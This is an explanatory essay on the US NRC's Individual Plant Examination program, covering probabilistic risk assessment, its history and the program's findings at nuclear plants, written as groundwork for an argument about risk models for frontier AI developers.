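# The NRC's Individual Plant Examination program and the case for requiring risk models of frontier AI developers

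## What is a plant risk model, and why did the NRC want one for every plant?

In 1988 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, began the Individual Plant Examination program, which asked the operator of every American plant to search it for weaknesses. Most operators responded with a probabilistic risk assessment, a numerical model of how their plant might come to a serious accident. Such a model helps a regulator judge how much a broken safeguard matters. If an inspector finds a backup generator that will not start, for example, its importance depends on what else would have to go wrong before anyone was harmed. NRC staff use risk models of individual plants to estimate the importance of the deficiencies that inspectors find, as the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains. A regulator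 of artificial intelligence (AI) who found a broken safeguard at a company that trains the most capable AI systems could not yet do the same, because there is no comparable risk model of the company. Whether regulators should require AI companies to build one depends a good deal on how the nuclear models came about and how well they worked.

### How the model works

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) lists the ways a system can fail, estimates how often each would happen, and states the consequences. *WASH-1400*, a short history published by the NRC (Bartel 2016), traces these three parts to the definition of risk in a 1981 article by John Garrick and Stanley Kaplan. A plant risk model is the PRA of one particular plant, kept in a form that analysts can rerun with changed inputs.

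The analysts mostly model ways a plant could fail to cool its fuel. Operators can stop a reactor's chain reaction promptly, but the radioactive fragments in the fuel keep producing heat, and if nothing carries that heat away, the fuel eventually melts. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), the first full-scale PRA of nuclear power plants, concluded that only melting fuel in the core could release large amounts of radioactivity. The basic output of a plant risk model is therefore the core damage frequency (CDF), the estimated number of core-damaging accidents per reactor per year. A CDF of 10⁻⁴ means one such accident in 10,000 years of running one reactor, or one a century across 100 similar reactors.

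The analysis starts from initiating events, the disturbances that end normal operation and force the plant's safety systems to respond. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, lists the four that NRC analysts first used to study operating events, including a loss of offsite power (the supply from the grid) and a small leak of reactor coolant. For each initiating event, analysts draw an event tree. The tree branches into success and failure at each system or human action meant to prevent core damage, and each path through it ends with the core either safe or damaged. A path that ends in damage is called an accident sequence. The core damage frequency (CDF) is the sum of the frequencies of all accident sequences.

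Every branch needs a probability, but complete failures of a safety system are usually too rare to estimate it from past failures. Analysts instead use a fault tree, which works backward from the failure of the whole system, through "and" and "or" logic, to the component failures, operator errors and maintenance errors that could cause it. Pumps and valves fail often enough for analysts to collect statistics on them, and analysts can use those statistics to calculate a failure probability even for a system that has never failed.

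There is a trap in the logic. Multiplying two failure probabilities gives the chance of a double failure only if the failures are independent, and sometimes they have one shared reason. Bartel's example is a pair of pumps that both fail because workers maintained both incorrectly. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and a small example shows how much it can matter. (The figures are illustrative and describe no real plant.)

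Suppose a plant loses offsite power 0.03 times a year, or about once in 33 years. It has two emergency diesel generators, either of which can power the cooling systems, and each fails on demand with probability 0.05. If both fail, the plant has lost all its alternating current, a condition known as station blackout, and the core suffers damage unless someone restores power in time. The chance that nobody does is 0.1. With independent failures, the frequency of this sequence is:

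0.03 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ a year

Now suppose that 5% of diesel failures come from a cause that disables both machines, such as contaminated fuel from a shared supply. The probability of a shared failure is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025, which happens to equal the whole double-failure probability in the first calculation. The chance that both fail separately drops slightly, to 0.0475 × 0.0475, or about 0.0023. Adding the two gives:

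0.03 × (0.0025 + 0.0023) × 0.1 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ a year

So a one-in-twenty share of common-cause failures nearly doubles the estimate. It also makes a third diesel less useful. Adding one would cut the estimate twentyfold if all failures were independent, but if the shared cause disables all three machines, the more realistic estimate falls by less than half, to about 7.8 × 10⁻⁶.

The same arithmetic can estimate how much risk a broken safeguard adds. If an inspector finds that one of the two diesels could not have started, the analyst sets its failure probability to 1 and recalculates. Assuming the diesels fail independently, the frequency rises to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ a year for as long as the diesel stays broken. At an otherwise identical plant with three diesels, the same fault would raise it only to 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ a year. The fault adds twenty times as much risk at the two-diesel plant, which is the basic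 reason for wanting a model of each plant.

All of this belongs to the first of three levels of PRA, which the NRC defined in a footnote to *Individual Plant Examination for Severe Accident Vulnerabilities* (1988), better known as Generic Letter 88-20. A Level I PRA estimates only the frequency of core damage. Level II also estimates how well the containment, the thick building around the reactor, would hold and what would escape. Level III adds estimates of how the escaped material would spread and affect people's health. Uncertainty grows with each level because Level II depends on the physics of molten fuel, and Level III also depends on the weather and how quickly people leave.

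### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

Regulators long managed without such numbers. Designers of early reactors had to show that a plant could withstand a set of "design-basis accidents", such as a major rupture in the cooling system, but did not have to design for events outside the set. Engineers chose the set by judging which accidents were credible, not by calculating probabilities. Bartel describes several failed attempts to calculate them. General Electric began one in 1953 for the Hanford reactors that made plutonium for weapons, but its statisticians did not understand the reactors, and its engineers lacked the statistics. In the mid-1960s a contractor to the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, put the probability of a catastrophic accident between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ a year. At the lower figure, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the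 universe before such an accident. The commission's staff recognised that the figures were far too optimistic and traced much of the error to common-cause accidents, the term that nearly doubled the diesel estimate above.

In 1970 Senator Mike Gravel asked to see an unpublished accident study with alarming results. The Atomic Energy Commission refused and promised a new study instead, and in 1972 it recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead it. Sixty people worked on the study over three years, and it cost about four million dollars. The NRC, which took over the regulation of nuclear power in January 1975, published the final report that October as the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400.

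Rasmussen's team put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one in 200 per year for the 100 reactors then expected by 1980. Bartel notes that this was higher than experts had supposed, but that the consequences of most accidents were smaller. The team estimated that a melt would most likely cause less than one death. It put the chance of an accident at any of the 100 plants killing 1,000 or more people at one in a million per year, and the NRC summary compared this with the chance of a meteorite killing as many in an American town. The team considered its probabilities uncertain by a factor of five in either direction. It acknowledged that nobody could prove the trees included every accident that mattered, but thought its systematic search made an important omission unlikely.

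The comparisons drew the most criticism. In 1977 Representative Morris Udall told the NRC that many people thought the study gave a misleading impression of certainty, and the NRC appointed seven experts under Hal Lewis, a physicist at Santa Barbara, to review it. In their September 1978 report, the experts endorsed the study's methods, praised fault trees in particular, and said regulators should use PRA more. But they also found that the executive summary overstated what the analysis could support, and that the study team had badly underestimated its uncertainties and dealt inadequately with earthquakes, fires and human error. Robert Budnitz, one of the seven, later stressed that the team had studied only two reactors. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary and agreed that the study's peer review had been inadequate.

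The review is better read as separating two uses of PRA, although newspapers at the time more or less treated it as a rejection of the method. A PRA can show which sequences contribute most to a plant's risk and what would reduce them, and it can also estimate the plant's absolute risk. An error shared across the inputs may leave the ranking of sequences roughly intact but still distort the absolute estimate. The NRC made much the same distinction when it warned against uncritical use of absolute values.

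The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania happened two months later. On 28 March 1979 a relief valve in the Unit 2 reactor stuck open while the control panel indicated that it had closed. Coolant escaped, the operators misunderstood what was happening, and about half of the fuel melted, though the radiation dose outside the plant was not significant. Rasmussen's team had found that small losses of coolant mattered more to risk than engineers had thought, and large ones less. Under the design-basis approach, a small leak should have been easy to handle, because the plant could in principle withstand a large one. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* credits the accident with restoring the study's reputation. That seems fair for the study's ranking of accidents, but a single accident is very little evidence of whether one in 20,000 was the right frequency.

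The official inquiries criticised relying on the design-basis method alone. The inquiry led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin concluded that the existing review was "not good enough to pinpoint many important design weaknesses", as quoted in the NRC's *Severe Accident Regulatory Decisions*, a history written for the agency's advisory committee on reactor safety. A presidential commission led by John Kemeny asked for continuing studies of accident probabilities and consequences. As the Lewis group had recommended, the NRC also began analysing precursors, which are events at working plants that might have led to core damage.

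### No undue risk, and a search at every plant

The NRC could act on these lessons through a general rule or by examining plants one at a time. In October 1980 it gave notice that it might require all plants to cope with accidents in which the core was already badly damaged. New evidence for examining plants individually came in the early 1980s from plant-specific PRAs, such as those for Zion in Illinois, Indian Point in New York and Limerick in Pennsylvania. By 1985 the NRC and its predecessor had sponsored 11 of these PRAs, and the industry had sponsored many more.

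The NRC's *Policy Statement on Severe Reactor Accidents Regarding Future Designs and Existing Plants* (1985) reported that each of these analyses had exposed "relatively unique vulnerabilities to severe accidents", which operators had generally been able to fix at low cost by changing procedures or making minor modifications. None had shown a need for fundamental design changes. A general rule would have suited such weaknesses poorly, because it would have imposed costs on every plant for a fault found at one, and it could not have specified faults that no one had yet looked for. The NRC therefore withdrew its 1980 notice.

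In its place, the five-member Commission that heads the NRC announced that existing plants posed no undue risk to the public and that it saw no present need for new regulations on severe accidents. It nevertheless expected the licensee of each operating reactor, the company that holds the licence, to search its plant for "outliers", meaning points of particular vulnerability to a core melt or to unusually poor containment performance.

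Part of the reason the NRC wanted a model of every plant was that the first conclusion concerned plants in general, and an average can be satisfactory even if one plant is bad. If 99 reactors have a core melt frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year, the figure from the *Reactor Safety Study*, and one has a frequency of 10⁻³, the average is about 6 × 10⁻⁵. That is only slightly higher, yet people living near the one reactor face twenty times the risk of a core melt that people near the others do. The Commission noted that a severe accident was more likely at some plants than at others and that each plant had its own leading contributors to the risk.

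US law distinguishes between adequate protection of the public, which the NRC must secure regardless of cost, and improvements beyond that level. Under the 1988 version of its backfit rule, the NRC can require such an improvement only if it substantially increases safety and justifies its cost. The NRC stated that a plant-specific review was not necessary to establish adequate safety. The review could still find weaknesses worth fixing in a plant that was already lawful and acceptably safe. Cheap repairs to serious weaknesses easily pass the cost test, while large redesigns seldom do.

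Commissioner James Asselstine wrote a long dissent. He thought the finding of no undue risk was unsupported. For a typical plant, he wrote, estimates of the core melt frequency ranged from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵ a year, and there was no evidence that the median of 10⁻⁴ was closer to the truth than either end. That range implied a 0.1% to 20% chance that an accident somewhere in the country would expose the public to lethal doses of radiation by the year 2000. He also objected that there were few PRAs, that they differed from one another, that there were no accepted guidelines for making or judging them, and that applying one plant's results to another was uncertain. Chairman Nunzio Palladino replied that precise statements of uncertainty require large amounts of data, which don't exist for very rare events, and that the agency could still test how much its decisions depended on the gaps in its knowledge.

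Palladino was right about the data, but that does not answer Asselstine's last point. The country then had about 90 licensed plants, with some 30 more expected, and the Commission was judging all of them partly from close study of a few. The Commission came close to admitting this when it said that one purpose of the plant-by-plant studies was to verify that conclusions from the reference plants held for each of the others. It had announced its conclusion before asking for the check. Many serious outliers would have cast doubt on the finding of no undue risk, and the policy statement provided for reopening that finding if significant new safety information appeared.

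Strictly speaking, the NRC wanted an examination of every plant, and the policy statement called only for a "limited-scope" accident analysis. But PRA had found the hidden weaknesses at the first plants, and the agency had no other method with a comparable record. The Commission gave itself two years to work out a systematic approach but took a little over three. The NRC sent the request to licensees as Generic Letter 88-20 on 23 November 1988.

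## What did Generic Letter 88-20 ask plants to do?

In Generic Letter 88-20, the NRC told every company with an operating licence or construction permit that "you are requested to perform an Individual Plant Examination" (IPE). The letter cited section 50.54(f) of the NRC's regulations, which requires licensees to answer the agency's written questions under oath or affirmation so that the agency can decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke the licence. Licensees therefore had to respond, but they were not required to have a risk model. At a public meeting in August 1988, NRC staff told the commissioners that requiring a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) of every plant would take a new regulation (*Briefing on Individual Plant Examinations Generic Letter*, 1988).

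Lando Zech, the NRC's chairman, nevertheless opened that meeting by describing a letter "requiring" each licensee to perform an examination. In practice he was close to right, because a company that declined would have had to say so under oath to the agency that licensed it. It is therefore fair to say that the NRC mandated examining plants and reporting the results, but not PRA, which was only one of the accepted methods.

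The reporting mattered because licensees did not always share their existing studies with the NRC. When Commissioner Thomas Roberts asked whether licensees had finished any PRAs without submitting them, Victor Stello, the head of the staff, guessed about half a dozen. He suspected that licensees kept them back because the staff would "probably do something with them".

### Purposes and scope

The NRC gave each utility four purposes:

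- to develop an appreciation of how severe accidents behave;
- to understand the most likely severe accident sequences at its own plant;
- to gain a more quantitative understanding of the overall probabilities of core damage and radioactive releases;
- if necessary, to reduce those probabilities by changing equipment and procedures.

Most of this concerns what the utility knows about its plant, and the letter asks for changes only "if necessary". The staff also told the commissioners that it was playing down "bottomline numbers" in favour of recovery procedures and accident management, consistent with the Lewis group's review.

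The request covered only accidents that begin inside the plant, including internal floods. The NRC put off studies of external events, such as earthquakes, high winds, external floods and transport accidents, and of internal fires, which it grouped with them. It asked for those studies later, in *Generic Letter No. 88-20, Supplement 4*. The agency's advisory committee on reactor safety had wanted plants to study internal and external events together, with a Level II PRA for every plant. Stello objected that this would delay the start by several years. Thomas Murley, who ran the reactor regulation office, warned that utilities might stop the PRAs they had under way while they waited for the NRC to settle on methods for external events.

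Commissioner Kenneth Rogers pointed out that if the work was split, a repair made after the internal study might get in the way of one found necessary in the later external study, and the utility would have to undo the first repair. Stello conceded that this could happen. The staff was probably right about the delay, but splitting the work also meant that the first core damage frequencies would leave out fires and earthquakes, both weak points of the *Reactor Safety Study*.

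The NRC gave special attention to whether plants could reliably remove the heat that fuel keeps producing after shutdown, which its staff had been studying since 1981. Six limited PRAs had shown that the weaknesses differed greatly from plant to plant, and the staff concluded that no general remedy, such as a dedicated cooling system for every plant, would be worth its cost. The NRC therefore made the question part of the IPE. It also let licensees use the examination to settle other open safety issues at their plants, which gave them a reason to do more than the minimum.

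### Three accepted methods

A licensee could respond with a PRA of at least Level I if the PRA used current methods and reflected the plant's current design. The licensee also had to analyse how the containment would perform after a core melt.

The second option was a shorter examination method from the Industry Degraded Core Rulemaking program (IDCOR), the nuclear industry's joint work on severe accidents. It let analysts adapt event trees from a reference plant instead of building every one from scratch. The NRC accepted it only for the analysis up to core damage, and only with enhancements that the staff set out in a letter dated 22 November 1988, the day before the generic letter. Plants that used the method still had to do the same containment analysis as the others.

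Finally, a licensee could propose any other systematic method, subject to the staff's approval.

Eric Beckjord, the head of the research office, told the commissioners that there was "really no question about it, the PRA is more thorough". He still wanted to let utilities choose, because plant personnel without a background in PRA could contribute more to an IDCOR study, and the utility could expand it into a PRA later. Stello argued that changing course would be unfair, because the NRC had led the industry to believe for three years that the IDCOR method would settle the matter. He said it would also make the industry less willing to cooperate next time. These are respectable reasons, but neither man claimed that the IDCOR method would find as much as a PRA.

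Murley guessed that licensees would split about evenly between the two. But most chose PRA, according to *Core damage frequency observations and insights of LWRs based on the IPEs*, a 1994 paper from Sandia National Laboratories, which analysed the results for the NRC. Their reasons must be partly inferred. Some already had a PRA, and the NRC let them submit it if they certified that it matched the current plant and that their own staff had been suitably involved. For the others, the NRC listed further uses for a PRA, which could support a request to change the plant's technical specifications (the operating limits attached to its licence), help with licence renewal, and rank possible modifications by their benefit. A licensee could also use one to argue that a problem found elsewhere did not justify action at its own plant.

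These uses would have appealed to a company that expected to argue with its regulator for decades. Murley also knew of plants doing PRAs simply for the better understanding they gave. One item on the NRC's list probably mattered little to utilities, because few had shown interest in the Integrated Safety Assessment Program. That program required a PRA and offered to schedule all of a plant's licensing issues together.

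### Cost and timing

The NRC estimated that each response would take an average of 8,100 person-hours over three years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about four person-years, or less than one and a half full-time staff throughout that period. At the NRC briefing, J. A. Murphy of the research office estimated that a Level I PRA would cost $500,000 to $750,000. Covering external events would add at least $200,000, and a Level II analysis would at least double the Level I cost. Going on to Level III would add only about $25,000.

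The two estimates do not match well. Dividing the $1 million to $1.5 million for Level I and II work by 8,100 hours gives between $120 and $190 an hour, which seems high for engineers' time in 1988. But the 8,100 hours were an average over all responses, including those from licensees that already had a finished PRA, so a new study probably took longer. Both figures are forecasts made before most of the work began, and licensees may have spent quite different amounts.

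The staff expected about 80 submissions from the 109 licensed plants, because some plants were nearly identical, and allowed six person-months to review each submission. That makes 40 person-years of review for roughly 320 person-years of analysis, or one hour of review for every eight hours of analysis.

The schedule slipped early. Brian Sheron of the NRC staff had told the commissioners that the letter would go out in August 1988 and the final guidance in November, with all submissions in by January 1992 and all reviews complete by January 1994. The letter went out in November 1988, and the NRC asked for results within three years. But licensees did not have to propose their plans until the guidance was final. That happened in August 1989, after the staff had issued a draft, held a workshop in Fort Worth and worked through written comments from 11 parties. On 29 August, the NRC's *Initiation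 of The Individual Plant Examination For Severe Accident Vulnerabilities* (1989), the first supplement to the letter, gave licensees 60 days to submit their plans. The Sandia paper of 1994 still described 78 plants as "expected to submit" and its own results as preliminary, so some studies may have been outstanding more than two years after the January 1992 target.

### The utility's own engineers

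The NRC asked licensees to use their own staff "to the maximum extent possible". Engineers who knew the plant's design, controls and procedures were to take part in both the analysis and its technical review. The NRC expected them to understand how the analysts had calculated the frequencies, what caused the leading contributors, and which improvements were worth making. It reasoned that a study would do the most good if its lessons became part of the plant's procedures and training, which would be hard if only outside consultants understood the study.

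Rogers was uncomfortable with this because PRA needs specialised skills that many utilities lacked. The staff expected contractors to do much of the work anyway. Beckjord said the contractors' capacity would limit how fast submissions arrived.

The NRC also asked for an independent in-house review of the process and the results. Under its final guidance, *Individual Plant Examination* (NUREG-1335, August 1989), the licensee was to name the reviewers and report their conclusions. If it had to use someone who had worked on the study, it should be confident that the person could be objective, and it could borrow reviewers from an adjacent unit. The consultancy Erin Engineering and Research wrote an *Individual Plant Examination review guide* to help utility teams check a study during its development or after its completion. The NRC did not ask for a review by anyone outside the company that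 had commissioned the study.

Analysts often assume that operators will notice a failure and correct it, an assumption that can greatly lower an estimate. In a more demanding provision, the NRC asked licensees to back each such assumption with a plant procedure giving assurance that the operators "can and will take the required action". In the station blackout example, the plant would need a procedure to support the analyst's assumption that people would restore power nine times out of ten.

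### What licensees had to send

Licensees sent the NRC a report of the results and kept the detailed record of the examination themselves. Under NUREG-1335, an independent expert should be able to reproduce any part of the calculations from the retained record.

In its 1989 guidance, the NRC moved the division between the tiers in the licensees' favour. The 1988 letter had required them to submit the fault trees for the systems that contributed most to core damage or poor containment performance, but now they were to keep the fault trees and produce them on request. The agency would thus receive the event trees and the estimated frequencies, but not all the logic used to calculate them, so it could audit a licensee's model but not rerun it from the report alone.

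Even a modest PRA produces a very large number of accident sequences, so Appendix 2 of the letter set out which ones to report. A licensee had to include any sequence that met at least one of these criteria:

- It contributed 10⁻⁶ or more a year to the core damage frequency.
- It contributed at least 5% of the plant's total.
- It had a frequency of at least 10⁻⁶ a year and could lead to containment failure with a release as large as certain categories in the *Reactor Safety Study*.
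- It contributed to a frequency above 10⁻⁷ a year of accidents in which radioactive material bypasses the containment.
- The utility judged it important for some other reason.

The blackout sequence calculated earlier (1.4 × 10⁻⁵ a year) would easily qualify. These limits applied to sequences described by the safety function that failed, such as core cooling. A licensee could instead describe sequences by the systems that failed. This divides the same risk among more sequences, so NUREG-1335 set lower limits for them. It also capped the list at the 100 most significant sequences.

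NUREG-1335 also asked licensees to discuss any sequence that fell below the core damage limits because credit for operators' recovery actions had cut its frequency more than tenfold. Without this requirement, one optimistic assumption about operators could keep a potentially serious sequence out of the report. Suppose a sequence has a frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year if nobody intervenes, but the analyst assumes that operators will fail to stop it only 2% of the time. The estimate falls to 10⁻⁷ a year, well below the first limit.

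The NRC stressed in both documents that the limits did not define a vulnerability. It gave no numerical definition of one, although the exercise was meant to find vulnerabilities. NUREG-1335 asked each utility to explain the criteria it had used, so two utilities with identical numbers could reach different conclusions about whether their plants had any vulnerabilities.

### What the NRC could do with the results

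The licensee first decided which vulnerabilities warranted correction, and the NRC expected it to correct those promptly. The NRC staff would then review the submission. If the plant did not meet existing regulations, the NRC would require a change regardless of cost, and cost would matter only in choosing among ways to comply. If the plant met the regulations but a further improvement would substantially increase protection, the staff would recommend it and supply the cost-benefit analysis required by the backfit rule, 10 CFR 50.109. Otherwise the staff would suggest no changes unless significant new safety information appeared.

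The backfit rule thus put the burden of proof on the agency. The NRC's yardstick at the time, which the staff was reconsidering, valued an avoided radiation dose at $1,000 per person-rem (one rem received by one person). The two-diesel plant from the earlier example shows how the test could work. A third diesel would cut the blackout frequency from about 1.43 × 10⁻⁵ to 0.78 × 10⁻⁵ a year. Suppose the plant has 30 years left to run and the accident would give the surrounding population a total dose of one million person-rem. The expected dose avoided is:

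(1.43 × 10⁻⁵ − 0.78 × 10⁻⁵) × 30 × 1,000,000 ≈ 195 person-rem

At $1,000 each, the benefit is $195,000, far less than the cost of installing a large diesel generator. If the shared cause of failure is contaminated fuel, and regular testing would eliminate it, the frequency would fall to about 0.68 × 10⁻⁵, slightly lower than with the generator, and testing fuel is cheap. The rule would therefore block the generator but allow the testing.

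The answer also depends on what counts as a benefit. The staff had not yet settled how to treat the avoided cost of damage to the plant and to property outside it. If the accident would also destroy a plant worth $2 billion, counting that loss would triple the benefit of the third diesel to $585,000.

If an improvement failed the rule's test but would significantly change the plant's risk profile or reduce an important uncertainty, the staff could still take it to the Commission. The staff also planned to compare submissions and warn other licensees when one plant reported a weakness that a similar plant had missed. Rogers asked what would happen if such a weakness emerged after the NRC had accepted the similar plant's study. Stello said the staff would go back to that plant.

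The NRC was just as cautious about containments. It told licensees not to expect demands for major changes until it had finished its research on how each type of containment would behave. It then passed on the lessons in supplements to the letter. In the first, it told licensees with Mark I containments, an early type used in boiling water reactors, that it expected them to "seriously consider" improvements such as a backup water supply that would work without normal or emergency AC power. The second, in 1990, covered strategies for managing accidents.

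The third supplement, the NRC's *Completion of Containment Performance Improvement Program and Forwarding of Insights* (1990), described a hazard at plants that rely on electric igniters to burn off hydrogen before it builds up. In a station blackout the igniters lose power, hydrogen accumulates, and the return of electricity could set off an explosion. The NRC expected licensees with such plants to evaluate this hazard in their IPEs and suggested a backup power supply as one remedy. It said the supplement contained no new requirements and needed no reply.

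### No duty to keep the study current

The NRC wanted each study to match the plant as it was when the licensee submitted the study. A licensee using an existing PRA had to certify that the PRA reflected the plant's current design and operation. The NRC also asked every licensee, in NUREG-1335, to explain how it had confirmed that its study represented the "as-built, as-operated plant".

Neither the letter and its appendices nor the reporting guidelines in NUREG-1335 included an instruction to update the study after that. A licensee that replaced a pump or rewrote a procedure the following year could leave its IPE as it was. Licensees did have to keep the detailed records for the duration of their licence or until something superseded them, which allowed for a newer study without requiring one. At the NRC briefing, Sheron described a "living PRA", which a plant could keep up to date and use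 daily to see how taking equipment out of service changed its risk. He presented it as an advantage of choosing PRA over the IDCOR method.

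## What did the examinations find, and how far could their numbers be trusted?

Licensees sent the NRC 75 submissions covering 108 reactor units, and the agency reviewed them as a set. It published its report, *Individual Plant Examination Program* (NUREG-1560), as a draft in November 1996 and in final form in 1997. The NRC wanted to learn what licensees had improved, which design features and assumptions affected the risk estimates, and how good the models were. The examinations were much better at finding weaknesses in particular plants than at producing numbers that anyone could reliably compare between plants.

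### The estimates and the leading accidents

American power reactors come in two types. In a boiling water reactor, the cooling water turns to steam inside the reactor vessel. A pressurized water reactor keeps that water liquid under high pressure and uses its heat to boil a separate supply in steam generators. *Core Damage Frequency (Reactor Design) Perspectives Based on IPE Results* (Camp, Dingman et al., 1996) compares the core damage frequencies that licensees reported for the two types. The average was lower for boiling water reactors. They have more systems for pumping water into the reactor, and their operators can lower the pressure more easily, which lets low-pressure pumps work too.

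But a reactor's type was a poor guide to its estimate, because the estimates for the two types overlapped considerably. Estimates for most boiling water reactors were within a factor of ten of one another, with a few outliers, including a two-unit plant whose reported risk was far lower than the rest. Among pressurized water reactors, Westinghouse plants with three coolant loops generally had the highest estimates and Babcock & Wilcox plants the lowest. The gap between the averages of those two groups was about as large as the spread within either one. The NRC put the reported figure at about 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year for each of two units at Dresden in Illinois, and at almost 5 × 10⁻⁵ for Unit 1 at Arkansas Nuclear One.

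At most plants the total came from many accident sequences, and none dominated. Operators of boiling water reactors generally found three large contributors. One was station blackout. The other two began with a transient, which is a disturbance that shuts the reactor down without a pipe break. In one, the plant then lost its means of injecting water, and in the other it lost its means of removing heat from the containment. Operators of pressurized water reactors generally found that blackouts, transients and loss-of-coolant accidents contributed most. Internal floods and failures to stop the chain reaction usually contributed little, though a few plants were exceptions.

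Camp and colleagues traced much of the difference between plants to support systems, which supply the electricity, cooling water, ventilation and compressed air that the main safety systems need to run. Plants with similar safety pumps may power and cool them quite differently. A small calculation, again with invented figures, shows why this matters.

Suppose a plant has two safety pumps, either of which can cool the core, and each fails on demand 1% of the time. Both need cooling water, which is unavailable 0.1% of the time. If the pumps have separate cooling supplies that fail independently, the chance of losing both pumps is:

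(0.01 + 0.001)² ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁴

If the pumps share one supply, the chance is:

0.001 + 0.01² ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻³

The second plant is about nine times as likely to lose both pumps, although the pumps are identical. Better pumps would barely help it, because the shared supply would still fail one time in a thousand.

Reactor coolant pump seals were a real case of the same problem. The pumps circulate water through a pressurized water reactor, and the seals around their shafts need cooling. If the cooling fails, the seals may leak and start a loss-of-coolant accident. At some plants the same cooling water system also served the pumps that would replace the lost water, so one failure could cause the accident and disable the response to it. Licensees at four plants (Calvert Cliffs, Turkey Point, Summer and Beaver Valley) classed some version of this as a vulnerability.

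### What counted as a vulnerability

The examinations were meant to find vulnerabilities, but only 19 licensees explicitly reported any. Four ran boiling water reactors and 15 ran pressurized water reactors. The NRC put the share of plants reporting vulnerabilities at about 20%.

That count says as much about definitions as about plants. The NRC had left each licensee to choose its own, and the licensees chose differently. Consider an imaginary plant with a total core damage frequency of 8 × 10⁻⁵ a year, of which one group of similar sequences contributes 4.4 × 10⁻⁵, or 55%. The main approaches would have judged it as follows:

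| Basis of the definition | Share of plants | Typical test for a vulnerability | Does the imaginary plant have one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines from NUMARC, an industry body | About 20% | One group of sequences exceeds 10⁻⁴ a year or half of the total | Yes |
| Numerical objectives linked to the NRC's safety goals | About 25% | The plant's total exceeds 10⁻⁴ a year, or large releases exceed 10⁻⁶ | No, if large releases are rare enough |
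| Relative contribution | About 25% | A feature contributes a "significant" or "disproportionately high" share | A matter of judgement |
| No explicit definition | About 30% | None | No answer |

Licensees also adjusted these tests. Several of those using the NUMARC guidelines dropped the percentage limit, because a large share of a small total may still be small. That argument is reasonable, but dropping the limit would change the answer for the imaginary plant from yes to no. The Tennessee Valley Authority used a threshold for the total of 5 × 10⁻⁴ a year, five times the usual figure, at its Browns Ferry, Sequoyah and Watts Bar plants. Some licensees held that a feature responsible for half of a plant's risk was not a vulnerability if similar plants had the same feature. By that standard, no licensee would list a serious weakness shared by a whole class of reactors.

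A plant that reported no vulnerability may have been safer than one that did, or its owner may have defined "vulnerability" more narrowly. The 20% is therefore not a reliable measure of how many plants had serious weaknesses. The specific problems that licensees described are more informative.

Engineers at the FitzPatrick plant in New York had changed the electrical supplies for some components of the system that removes heat from the reactor after shutdown. The examination showed that this change had unintentionally created a weakness: losing either of two electrical buses (the main distribution points for power) would disable three of the system's four loops. This sort of fault appears only when someone traces each component back to its power supply. The licensee considered connecting the fire-protection water system as a backup.

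Calvert Cliffs in Maryland had two steam-driven pumps for feeding water to its steam generators in an emergency. Because of the valve layout, maintenance on one pump's steam supply took both out of service. The licensee added isolation valves so that one pump could stay in service during this work. At Surry in Virginia, the most significant vulnerability was flooding of the turbine building from failed cooling water components. Gravity fed the water, so workers had few ways to stop it once a component broke.

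At Hope Creek in New Jersey, a loss of ventilation in the electrical switchgear rooms would have led, after a delay, to a loss of power and cooling. The licensee wrote a procedure for cooling the rooms by other means, and including it in the analysis lowered the plant's estimated core damage frequency by a factor of about 100. The published figure therefore depended heavily on the assumption that operators would carry out the procedure.

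### More than 500 improvements

Nearly all licensees, including those that reported no vulnerabilities, listed changes worth making, and the NRC counted more than 500 in total. For boiling water reactors, about half were changes to equipment and 40% were changes to procedures or operations. For pressurized water reactors, the proportions were roughly reversed. Common changes included better diesel generators, portable generators for charging batteries, instructions for shedding electrical load so that batteries would last longer, and alternative ways to cool rooms and pump seals.

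Some changes brought large estimated benefits at little cost. Dresden's operators changed a procedure and their training so that low-pressure pumps would draw water from a different tank when the usual pool became too hot. The licensee estimated that this would reduce the core damage frequency by about 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year, which is as large as the whole frequency it reported for each unit. At LaSalle, also in Illinois, a circuit fault could disable a cooling system when power failed and then returned. A new procedure and training cut the contribution of the accident sequences involved from roughly 20% of the total to 1%. Equipment could also help, though less. Arkansas Nuclear One expected a 23% reduction at Unit 1 from an extra diesel generator and 14% from more battery capacity.

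The NRC thought that the changes had benefited safety and might not have happened without the examinations. The first claim is easy to accept, and the second probably holds for faults like FitzPatrick's. But many of the improvements concerned station blackout, and licensees were already making changes to comply with a separate NRC rule on it. The NRC found that most of the blackout improvements at the oldest boiling water reactors came from that work. The licensee of Pilgrim, in Massachusetts, had added a third diesel generator before the plant's examination and highlighted no new changes afterwards.

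The count also includes improvements that licensees only intended to make. When licensees submitted their studies, they had carried out about 65% of the equipment changes and 45% of the procedural changes listed for boiling water reactors. The figures for pressurized water reactors were 45% and 35%. Some licensees included their improvements in the core damage frequency they reported and others did not, which is another reason the frequencies are hard to compare.

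### Three reasons for the spread

Camp and colleagues attributed the variation between plants to differences in design, modelling assumptions and the data used in the models. Differences in design reflect real differences in safety, as can differences in plant data if the equipment really is more reliable, but differences in modelling assumptions affect only the estimates.

Pressurized water reactors differed in how they supplied their emergency pumps with water after a pipe break. The pumps first draw from a storage tank. Before the tank runs dry, operators or an automatic system must switch them to the water that has collected at the bottom of the containment. All ten Combustion Engineering plants made the switch automatically, but 35 other plants needed operators to do at least part of it. A large tank gives operators more time, and some plants could refill theirs. At Haddam Neck in Connecticut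 the tank drained quickly, so analysts assigned a high probability of error to the switch. The licensee looked for a way to stop some of the pumps sooner so the water would last longer.

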